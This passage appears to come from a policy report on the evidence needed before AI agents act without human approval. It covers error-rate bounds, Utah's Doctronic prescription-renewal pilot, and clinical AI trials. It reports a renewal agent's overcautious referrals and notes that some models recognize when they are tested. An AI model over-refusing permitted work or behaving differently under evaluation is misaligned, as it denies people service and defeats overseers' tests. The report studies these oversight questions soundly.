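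The mix of cases may change too. Suppose an agent makes errors in 0.1% of simple cases and 3% of complex ones. While staff handle most of the complex cases, only 5% of the agent's cases are complex, and its overall error rate is about 0.25%. If the operator later sends it every case and the complex share rises to 20%, the overall rate rises to 0.68%, even though the rate for each type is unchanged. Tunctürk and colleagues call the mix of cases the operational profile, and recommend estimating the failure rate for each type separately before combining the estimates. An operator can then recalculate the overall rate for the mix it expects.

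For an action the agent has never taken, the formula gives a bound of 100% because there are no cases. A thousand correct address changes are very weak evidence about refunds. Even familiar work can contain an untested condition. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers in shadow mode. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting names dropped the accents from Vietnamese letters. The rule could have gone on to cause similar misses for other customers with accented names. Tuan and Sanyal propose that both the number of test scenarios and the pass mark should rise with an agent's autonomy. That is sensible, but they present it as a design requirement and don't derive how steep the rise should be.

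### Carrying evidence across an update

Suppliers often replace a model while an operator is still collecting cases. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that is applicable. A test result for last month's model remains a true record of that model, but it may not apply to the current one. Evidence can also stop applying when the agent stays the same but its environment changes. Shajari's example is a trading agent that was evaluated in calm markets and then meets a severe disruption.

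Starting again from zero after every update may be too strict, since the new version is often similar to the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence carries over. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles needed for the claim in their example. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs 19 million more, and at 80%, about 170 million more. Scaled to the payment agent, that is roughly 2,100 or 19,000 clean cases on top of the original 7,500.

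At 80%, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version had met its target but believes only that the new one is probably no worse. If engineers have direct evidence about the new version, such as a full repeat of the original tests, they may do better to assess it from scratch. If a supplier replaces a model without explaining what has changed, even 80% may be too high.

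### Agreement, outcomes and recognizing a test

A reviewer's agreement with an agent is only a proxy for the actual outcome, because the reviewer and the agent can make the same mistake. A physician and an agent can both overlook a drug interaction, and a bank clerk can approve an agent's payment to an account that both wrongly believe is genuine. Safety engineers call such proxies leading indicators, and they call accidents and injuries lagging indicators. Bishop and colleagues describe the main concern as establishing how the two are related. Zhao and colleagues warn against basing safety claims on the trend in "disengagements", when a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. A fall in rejections of an agent's proposals has the same weakness, and it may also mean that reviewers have stopped checking.

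Agreement can be measured immediately, but patient outcomes may take months, so operators will have to use both. They can follow a random sample of approved cases until the outcomes are known, then estimate how many errors agreement misses. Sometimes an independent answer is available immediately. Tunctürk and colleagues, for example, counted an agent's output as correct only if it matched the official chemical record, even when several agents agreed on another answer.

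Rao and colleagues reported that some models can also recognize when they are being tested. Live cases under prior approval are less artificial, but the agent's instructions may still include a statement that a person will check its work. An operator can test whether this statement affects the agent's proposals by omitting it from some runs and comparing the results. The harness still enforces approval in those runs.

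### Reliability apart from average accuracy

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how safely they would work alone. Rabanser and colleagues measured some of these differences in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, and ran every task five times.

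Consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If its success rate on a task is *s*, its consistency on that task is (2*s* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. One always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds four times out of five on every task, so its consistency is 0.36. An operator may be able to identify the tasks the more consistent agent fails and send them to staff. The less consistent agent could fail on any case, so a single successful test shows little about its next attempt.

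Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The researchers reworded instructions, made tools fail in 20% of calls and changed data formats, then divided the agent's accuracy under each change by its normal accuracy. Most models lost little accuracy when tools failed or formats changed, but many lost more when instructions were reworded. That is worrying for an agent that takes requests from the public, because customers will phrase the same request in many ways.

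The team also asked each agent how confident it was after every task. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds in about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Deciding which cases need a person also requires discrimination, which means that the agent reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models. A rule that sends low-confidence cases to staff may therefore work for one kind of task and fail for another.

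Overall, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, much less than accuracy did. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Consistency remained low in all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The newest models broke fewer safety rules, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation in the airline tasks.

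The study's sample is small enough that an agent that passed all 26 airline tasks could still fail on almost 11% of similar ones. A language model judged the safety violations, and the researchers used only one harness for each benchmark, so a different harness could change the results. Models released since mid-2026 may do better. The findings are good evidence that average accuracy is a poor guide to reliability, but they can't establish how reliable a particular clinic's or bank's agent is. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, since an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when acting autonomously.

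### What a sound evidence claim must state

The claim "The agent has handled 9,400 payments with a 99% approval rate" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. The table gives a fuller claim for a hypothetical manufacturer that wants to let its agent make small payments without approval.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | One model version, with the same instructions, tools and permissions from 1 March to 31 May |
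| Work covered | Payments of up to £5,000 to existing suppliers with no recent change of account |
| Supervision | Prior approval; reviewers judged the original proposals |
| Selection | A random sample of 1,250 from 9,400 proposals, with the size fixed on 1 March |
| Standard of correctness | Payee, account and amount match the supplier's contract |
| Reviewers' accuracy | Caught 46 of 50 realistic planted errors |
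| Failures | No wrong accounts or amounts; six wrong reference numbers |
| Bound on serious errors | 0.26% at 95% confidence, taking the reviewers' catch rate at face value |
| Dependence | 310 suppliers; the bound is about 1% if each counts once |
| Cases left out | 380 that the agent passed to staff and 22 runs that crashed |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions, or a marked change in the mix of payments |

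The manufacturer can now compare the risk with the cost of review. At 0.26%, about 24 of the next 9,400 payments could be seriously wrong. If each were for the full £5,000 and the manufacturer recovered none of the money, it would lose about £120,000. With the more cautious bound, the loss could approach £500,000. These are upper limits rather than forecasts, but a company that couldn't bear such losses could start with a £500 limit per payment, which would cut both figures to a tenth.

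## What happened when Utah let an AI agent renew prescriptions in stages?

Utah planned to let an AI agent renew prescriptions in three phases, with physicians approving every renewal at first and only checking occasionally by the end. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot with Doctronic, the health technology company behind the agent, on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. It called the pilot the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions on renewals. The published results all come from phase one, when physicians still approved every renewal. They show how often physicians agreed with the agent, but not how it performs alone.

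### What the agreement allowed

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, it is the final contract, which the office, Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed in October 2025. Under this arrangement, which Utah calls "regulatory mitigation", the Division agreed not to enforce certain state licensing rules against Doctronic for 12 months, as long as the company followed the procedures in its proposal.

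The agent could renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider had already written it. It could not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The list of permitted drugs (the formulary) had 192 entries, from vitamin E and hay fever tablets to the blood thinner apixaban and flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms.

A renewal was to proceed as follows:

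1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches. If it can't do this, it turns the patient away.
3. The system looks up the patient in Surescripts, which holds records of the prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If a newer prescription has a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
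4. The agent asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The agent applies clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician.

The agent also had to refer a case when it found conflicting information, signs of a drug-related complication, or more clinical complexity than a preset threshold allowed. Patients could ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists would see that a renewal came from an AI system and could send it back to a Doctronic physician. The company promised to log every decision point and have a second language model review every conversation.

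Each month, Doctronic had to report how many requests the agent had accepted and refused, how many of each physicians had reviewed, and how often they agreed. The reports also had to include a random sample of cases, patients' complaints and any harm the company learned of. Limiting the reports to known harm is a weakness, because a patient who falls ill after a bad renewal may go to a hospital that has never heard of Doctronic, and the agreement doesn't require the company to follow up a sample of patients to find out.

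### Three phases without a pass mark

| Phase | Cases | Physician review | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Share of requests the agent approves; agreement with physicians; successful transmission to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
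| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time to renewal |

The agreement calls these measures "benchmarks" but doesn't set a number for any of them. As written, it could let an agent enter phase two with an agreement rate of 99% or 85%. The share of requests approved is also a strange measure of readiness, since it rises whether the agent becomes more accurate or more careless. None of the benchmarks measures harm to patients, which appears only among the reporting duties.

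Later documents don't give the missing number. In April 2026 the state wrote that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before phase two. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated since it approved further pilots, adds that the office must approve the move. The move therefore depends on officials' judgement of the results, and outsiders can't check whether Doctronic has earned it.

Utah did set numerical thresholds for another company, Legion Health, whose agent renews psychiatric maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the agent on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Even these thresholds are less strict than they sound. An agent could pass the first with four disagreements and still have a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%. But making the thresholds public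 makes it harder to lower them after seeing the results.

Accounts of the Doctronic pilot conflict on whether phase one covers 250 cases in total or 250 for each type of drug. The signed agreement set a total of 250 patients, but the office has since changed the rule. According to its FAQ page, each medication group now advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group.

This improves on the old rule, under which 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets could have released blood thinners from prior approval. How much it helps depends on the groups, which the FAQ page doesn't list. The original formulary has nine classes, and if these are the groups, phase one would need 2,250 prescriptions in all. One class, "Inflammation/Pain", contains both the allergy drug cetirizine and the steroid prednisone. An agent could complete phase one for that class mostly by renewing allergy tablets,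 and then renew prednisone without prior approval.

The new rule also counts prescriptions, whereas the agreement counted patients. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's chief executives, has said that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third renewal. Two hundred and fifty prescriptions may therefore involve far fewer than 250 patients. Even if no errors are found, the true error rate could be above 1.2%, the upper bound for 250 independent cases with no errors.

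The other conflict is about how many cases are reviewed in phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10%. The agreement requires physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients, and the FAQ page's list of contract changes doesn't mention reducing that review. Phase three's review rate is 5–10%, so the article's 10% figure may belong to that phase.

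A physician reviewing every renewal retrospectively would have the chance to spot rare harmful mistakes that a 10% sample could easily miss, though perhaps after the patient had collected the drug. The agreement sets no deadline for these reviews.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%, which a second physician then reviewed. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Physicians thought 69% of the agent's referrals were appropriate and 31% were overcautious.

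Neither outlet gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Without that number, nobody can calculate how uncertain the percentages are. The table shows what they would mean if there had been 250 requests, an illustrative figure.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 180 |
| – first physician agreed | 164 |
| – only the second physician agreed | 11 |
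| – neither agreed | 5 |
| Agent referred the case to a physician | 70 |
| – physician found the referral appropriate | 48 |
| – physician found it overcautious | 22 |

With these numbers, the true share of recommendations that neither physician would accept could be nearly 6%. We could learn very little from the percentages if there were only a tenth as many cases.

The second review, which produced the 97% figure, could also only raise the acceptance rate from 91%, because it covered only the renewals that the first physician doubted. If second physicians had also checked the 164 renewals that the first ones accepted, and had objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have accepted only about 156 of the 180, or 87%. A fairer test would also send a random sample of accepted renewals for a second opinion.

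Fierce Healthcare plausibly attributes the gap to the disagreement expected between any two reviewers. If physicians disagree with 9% of renewals written by other physicians, 91% agreement is as good as human practice. But the pilot's published figures don't include that comparison. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* now calls for companies to issue quarterly public reports comparing their agents' disagreement rate with a measured rate between humans.

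The reviewers in these results were Doctronic's own physicians, who may have been careful but worked for a company that wanted the agent to advance. The agreement doesn't require them to decide on a case before seeing the agent's recommendation. The published results include no test with planted errors, so they can't show whether the reviewers became habituated.

A more basic problem is that physicians judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a diagnosis, the physician could agree with a renewal that was wrong. According to minutes from a Utah Medical Licensing Board meeting, board chair Alan Smith warned that the AI's interpretation can only be as good as its information and that patients sometimes omit their medical history, intentionally or not.

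The results still suggest that the agent rarely proposed anything a physician found plainly unreasonable, and that it erred towards caution when it referred cases. But both 91% and 97% are below the 98% that Utah requires of Legion. The comparison is rough because a request for more information is not the same as a refusal, and Legion's rate may count such requests differently.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to the overcautious referrals. The state office, quoted by TechTarget, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was not rushing to reduce it. If Doctronic makes the agent less cautious, the earlier agreement rate will have been measured on a more cautious version than the one in use. The cases that the agent used to refer are also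 likely to be harder than those it already approved.

Doctronic's evidence from before the pilot has even less to do with renewals. Its proposal cites a study that its two chief executives co-wrote, covering 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of the visits, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, but a clinician renewing a blood pressure drug needs to know whether the patient's kidney function has changed over the past year.

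Fierce Healthcare reports that the office has started an independent review, which could resolve some of these doubts. According to the FAQ page, outside auditors and academic health organizations examine decision logs with patients' identities removed, but the page gives no findings. A useful review would include cases that the company's physicians accepted and let reviewers see medical records that the agent didn't have.

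### Renewing drugs without the medical record

Surescripts records can show that a patient collected a drug, but they don't include the blood tests, diagnoses or hospital notes that might be a reason to stop it. In the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the state considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full electronic record before renewing a prescription.

The office decided against a strict requirement. It pointed out that pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from dispensing records alone, and that telehealth services often renew drugs for patients whose records they don't have. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and that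 it record the reason if they decline.

The memo acknowledges that the comparison is weak. Emergency doctors can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Past records also matter most in treating chronic disease, which is all the pilot covers.

The argument is less convincing where it relies on the formulary, which the office says already leaves out the drugs for which a full record would matter most. The memo's own examples of useful laboratory results include kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins, and both are on the formulary. The first physicians' requests for laboratory results suggest that the gap affects real cases.

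In the same memo, the office proposed removing flecainide and similar heart rhythm drugs, and adding checks for several others. For example, before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the agent would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned procedures. A "yes" to any question would send the case to a physician. Patients on these drugs would also need current laboratory results on file and a physician's visit at around 90 days. The FAQ page confirms that flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, have been removed. Its list of contract changes doesn't mention the record-sharing rule or the extra checks, so their status is unclear.

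### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that review, it warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that nobody had consulted it before the state signed the agreement.

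The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that physicians were still approving every renewal. It invited the board to examine agreement rates and escalations as the data came in. It also complained that board members had written their letter outside a public meeting.

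The reply is a reasonable defence of phase one if the physicians check properly. But it does little to answer the board's main objection, which is to the renewals without a physician's judgement that begin in phase two. The board compares the agent with a physician who reassesses the patient, while the office's memo compares it with busy clinics where a covering clinician approves refills with little individual review. If such clinics are typical, the agent's questions may be more thorough than those many patients get now, though the office acknowledges that precise national data on the depth of these reviews are limited.

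Relations have improved since then. The board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals. Other physicians remained worried, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, took a more favourable view of the design. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), first published in JAMA Health Forum, credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, including physician review of the first 250 patients. But TechTarget reports that Mello found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a patient was harmed. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted product with less scrutiny than the original received.

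Her concern about accountability proved well founded. When the office examined Doctronic's terms of service, it found a clause saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a cap on damages of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The office now says on its FAQ page that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

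Physicians' responsibility is still unclear. The FAQ page tells patients that a licensed physician is accountable for every renewal and that licensing standards are "untouched". In the signed agreement, however, the Division promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. That physician may never have seen the case, though the patient can still sue.

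### Incidents, attacks and benefits

About three months after launch, the office published a status update on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Using a published scale, the company had rated the agent's disagreements with physicians as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. This is mildly reassuring, but physicians were approving every renewal at the time, so even a mediocre agent would probably have caused no serious incidents.

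An outside team had also deliberately attacked the system, a practice known as red teaming, and found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and that firm blocks prevented the agent from dispensing controlled substances. Its conclusion about typical users doesn't cover someone who tries to deceive the agent, for example to get a drug for someone else. The update doesn't describe the vulnerabilities or indicate whether Doctronic fixed them.

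There was no robust evidence of benefit either, because the office had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. The office had heard praise for the service's round-the-clock hours, range of languages and quick answers. But the case for the pilot is that easier renewals will keep people on their medication, which takes longer to test. Testing it also requires a comparison with similar patients who renew in the usual way, because people who seek out an online refill service may already be unusually keen to keep taking their drugs.

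### More pilots before the first had finished

By October 2026, Utah had approved four more clinical pilots. Three involve prescriptions (Legion, Nolla Health and August AI), and the fourth is Expect Fitness. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that August AI would handle routine refills and Expect Fitness would design pelvic floor exercise plans, but neither had begun by 8 October.

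| Pilot | Permitted work | Cases under prior approval | Agreement required to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 drugs | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | No published number |
| Legion | Renewals of psychiatric maintenance drugs | 250 requests | Over 98% |
| Nolla | First prescriptions and refills of acne creams and gels | 100 patients | At least 95%, with no missed safety blocks |

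Nolla's agent goes further than Doctronic's because it assesses new patients and chooses their treatment. A good record on renewals is weak evidence that an agent can do this well, since a renewal starts from a diagnosis a clinician has already made. But the possible harm is smaller, because the agent can choose only from approved topical treatments and must turn away or refer children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. That may justify a lower pass mark than Legion's, though an agent with five disagreements in 100 cases could have a true disagreement rate of about 10%.

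Sources also differ on the rules for Nolla. ASCO AI in Oncology describes approval by one physician for the first 100 patients, daily retrospective reviews for the next 500, and then weekly reviews of a sample. The office's FAQ describes approval by two independent physicians, "hundreds of cases" before promotion, weekly retrospective reviews, and then monthly checks of at least 10%. The FAQ gives these as general rules for pilots of this kind, so Nolla's contract may differ.

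The newer rules are clearly better at handling serious failures. After a severe adverse event or critical failure in a pilot like Nolla's, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, stop letting the AI act without approval, and return to full physician review. Doctronic's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time, but it doesn't automatically reduce the AI's authority after such an event.

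Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state's expansion includes external evaluators, who the office says will vet new proposals. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the experiment.

Utah can waive only its own rules, so questions of federal law remain unresolved. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether federal law lets an AI tool prescribe. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, so these questions may have little practical effect for now.

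Utah expanded the work that AI agents may do before it had published results from any phase in which an agent acted without prior approval. Each company still starts under full physician review, and Doctronic's own permissions have narrowed, with two drugs removed and a stricter test for advancing to the next stage. But *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) notes that the new pilots could eventually provide treatment without human review.

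As of December 2026, public records don't show which phase Doctronic's pilot is in or whether it is still running. Fierce Healthcare reported that it was in phase one seven months after the partnership began. The pilot's 12-month term ended in October, and according to the FAQ page, any extension needs a new decision from the office. The office now expects companies to publish the date of each phase change and the results that triggered it. For Doctronic, those results would also show what level of agreement the state considers good enough.

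## What other evidence bears on clinical agents acting alone?

Utah's published results cover only renewals that physicians approved one by one. To judge how a clinical agent would perform alone, a hospital or regulator has to use other evidence, most of which comes from simpler AI systems or simulated patients.

### Few studies of live systems

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews peer-reviewed studies of how clinical AI performs after development. Of 628 distinct records from databases searched up to February 2026, 18 qualified. Only a few of these studies monitored systems in live or near-live use. The others tested systems in new settings, developed ways to detect drift, or examined how hospitals organize oversight.

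The review describes the live evidence as limited because it is observational, often comes from a single institution, and is concentrated in radiology and in wealthy countries. It found no trial of whether any monitoring method improves patients' outcomes. It classed the studies of language models as safety tests before deployment, so the live evidence mostly concerns simpler tools, such as software that flags bleeding on brain scans. The search did not cover preprints, regulators' databases or company reports, so some hospitals may be monitoring agents without appearing in the review.

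The studies they did find show how a single accuracy figure can mislead. Kwong and colleagues ran a model silently on new patients, and it performed markedly worse than it had in earlier tests. Kim and colleagues showed that a model that works well can appear to get worse. For example, if an agent warns that a patient is likely to bleed and a doctor changes the drug, the patient may never bleed, and the warning then looks like a mistake. Retraining the agent on such records could teach it to stop warning.

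El Arab and colleagues also set out which claims each kind of study can support. The table adapts part of their framework and adds a row for randomized trials.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it can't establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the developer's past cases | Initial accuracy | Accuracy elsewhere or safe routine use |
| Test at another hospital or in a later period | Whether accuracy changes with the setting | Safe routine use |
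| Shadow mode | How the system handles local cases in real time | How clinicians and the system affect each other |
| Monitoring in live use | That monitoring can detect problems in practice | That one way of monitoring leads to better outcomes than another |
| Randomized trial | Whether a whole arrangement, including its staff, changes outcomes | The effect of a different arrangement or a later version |

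### Selective autonomy

Under selective autonomy, an agent acts alone on some cases and sends the rest to a person. The operator needs a signal that separates likely mistakes from likely successes before the agent acts. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) compared several such signals in an agent that can run entirely on a hospital's own computers.

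The agent questions a simulated patient, requests test results and submits a diagnosis. Another language model plays the patient, using facts from a real record. The main test used 551 past cases from one hospital, each with one of seven conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. The most useful signal was behavioural consistency, which the researchers measured as follows:

1. The agent works through the same case five times from the beginning. Its output varies, so it may ask different questions or reach a different diagnosis each time.
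2. A separate program turns each final diagnosis into a list of numbers, *e*, so that diagnoses with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The researchers calculate the similarity of every pair of lists. Five runs give ten pairs.
4. They average the results and limit the score to the range from 0 to 1.

For *N* runs, the average is

*C* = [2 / (*N*(*N* − 1))] × Σ cos(*e<sub>i</sub>*, *e<sub>j</sub>*)

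where the sum covers each pair once and cos is a standard measure of similarity, equal to 1 for lists that point in the same direction. Suppose four runs end in "appendicitis" and one in "diverticulitis", and the similarity between the two is 0.6. Six pairs score 1 and four score 0.6, so *C* is 0.84. With a threshold of 0.90, this case would go to a physician.

At that threshold, the agent kept 272 of the 551 cases (49.4%) and got 98.9% of them right, compared with 90.6% accuracy across all cases. It made three errors on the cases it kept, so its true error rate on similar cases could be almost 3%. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a weaker guide to which cases the agent should keep. With a threshold of 0.98 on that probability, the agent kept only 22.5% of cases and got 97.6% of them right.

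Consistency was also a better indicator of missing information than the model's probabilities. In a stress test, the researchers removed the medical history from the simulated patient, which then made up its answers. Accuracy fell to 70.2% and consistency dropped sharply, but the model's probabilities changed much less. For pneumonia, they rose as accuracy fell. An operator relying on these probabilities might therefore let the agent continue after it had lost much of the information it needed.

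### What the simulated cases leave untested

Consistency can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. The researchers also tested the agent on 990 harder and more varied cases from published case reports. At best, it was 89.9% accurate on the 32% of cases that it kept, so about one in ten of its unsupervised diagnoses counted as wrong. In one case, it diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the patient's high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. Some of the other diagnoses counted as wrong were reasonable for a first consultation, such as a heart attack where the expected answer was Takotsubo syndrome, which can look like one.

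The threshold also depends on the software. At a threshold of 0.85, replacing the program that compares the diagnoses raised the share of cases kept from 62.6% to 73.9% but did not improve accuracy. A hospital would have to set its own threshold and check it again after such a change.

Repeating the interview would be difficult in live use, because few patients would answer the same questions five times. A hospital could interview the patient once and rerun only the agent's reasoning, but if the agent had failed to ask about a symptom, all five runs would lack that information and might reach the same wrong answer. Running a case five times also uses about five times as much computing.

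Every patient in the main test had one of the seven conditions, but an emergency department also sees people with none of them. The test ended with a diagnosis, so it couldn't measure whether an error led to harmful treatment or whether someone corrected it in time.

It also didn't measure how physicians would handle the 279 cases that the agent passed on to them. The agent's diagnosis was right in 230 of these, and physicians who saw it before making their own might miss some of the 49 errors. The agent was also less accurate for older patients, who often have more to lose from a mistake. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues accept that hospitals need prospective studies and checks for bias to find out how the approach would work in practice.

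### A randomized trial of AI and radiologists

A randomized trial can measure some of these missing effects, including how staff respond to AI. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for breast cancer screening by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual in European screening. In the AI group, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of scans in that group.

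The score affected both how many radiologists read each mammogram and how they read it. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists could see the score while reading, but were told to turn on the AI's marks around suspicious areas only at the end. The researchers wanted the score to create a "beneficial bias", with low scores discouraging unnecessary recalls and high scores making missed cancers less likely. Radiologists were also told to recall women in roughly the top 1% for risk unless the AI's finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they were clearly not just following the score.

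| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In a mammography screening trial, AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that radiologists missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in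 fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction, but the true effect could plausibly lie between 35% fewer and 18% more. That range met the trial's goal, which was to show that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so 65 of the extra cancers have no counterpart in the standard group so far. Many of them might have appeared at the next screening, in which case the AI helped radiologists find them early, but some might never have caused harm. The extra cancers were mostly small and invasive, and the low-grade, non-invasive kind, which is least likely to become dangerous, did not increase. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly. Later screening rounds should help show how much women gained from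 the extra detections.

AI support can also make radiologists miss more cancers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 scans, half of which showed cancer. With AI support, the share of cancers they found fell from 81% to 75%, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%. The AI's settings suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Testing the AI alone would not have shown how it changed the radiologists' decisions.

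These effects may also change over time. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women in the Swedish trial found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The final figures were 6.4 and 5.0. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more. That is plausible, but chance may explain some of the change. Too much trust could also eventually lead to automation bias.

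For clinical agents, the trial's design is more useful than its results. A radiologist read every scan. The trial supports using one reader instead of two for lower-risk scans, with standard reading as a safe fallback, which was used for the 342 scans the software failed to analyse. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

A similar trial could randomly assign patients to a prescription agent or to ordinary renewals, then compare hospital admissions. It would have to be very large to detect rare harms. The Swedish researchers needed about 100,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in an outcome that affected fewer than two in every 1,000.

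### ADVOCATE and its supervisory agent

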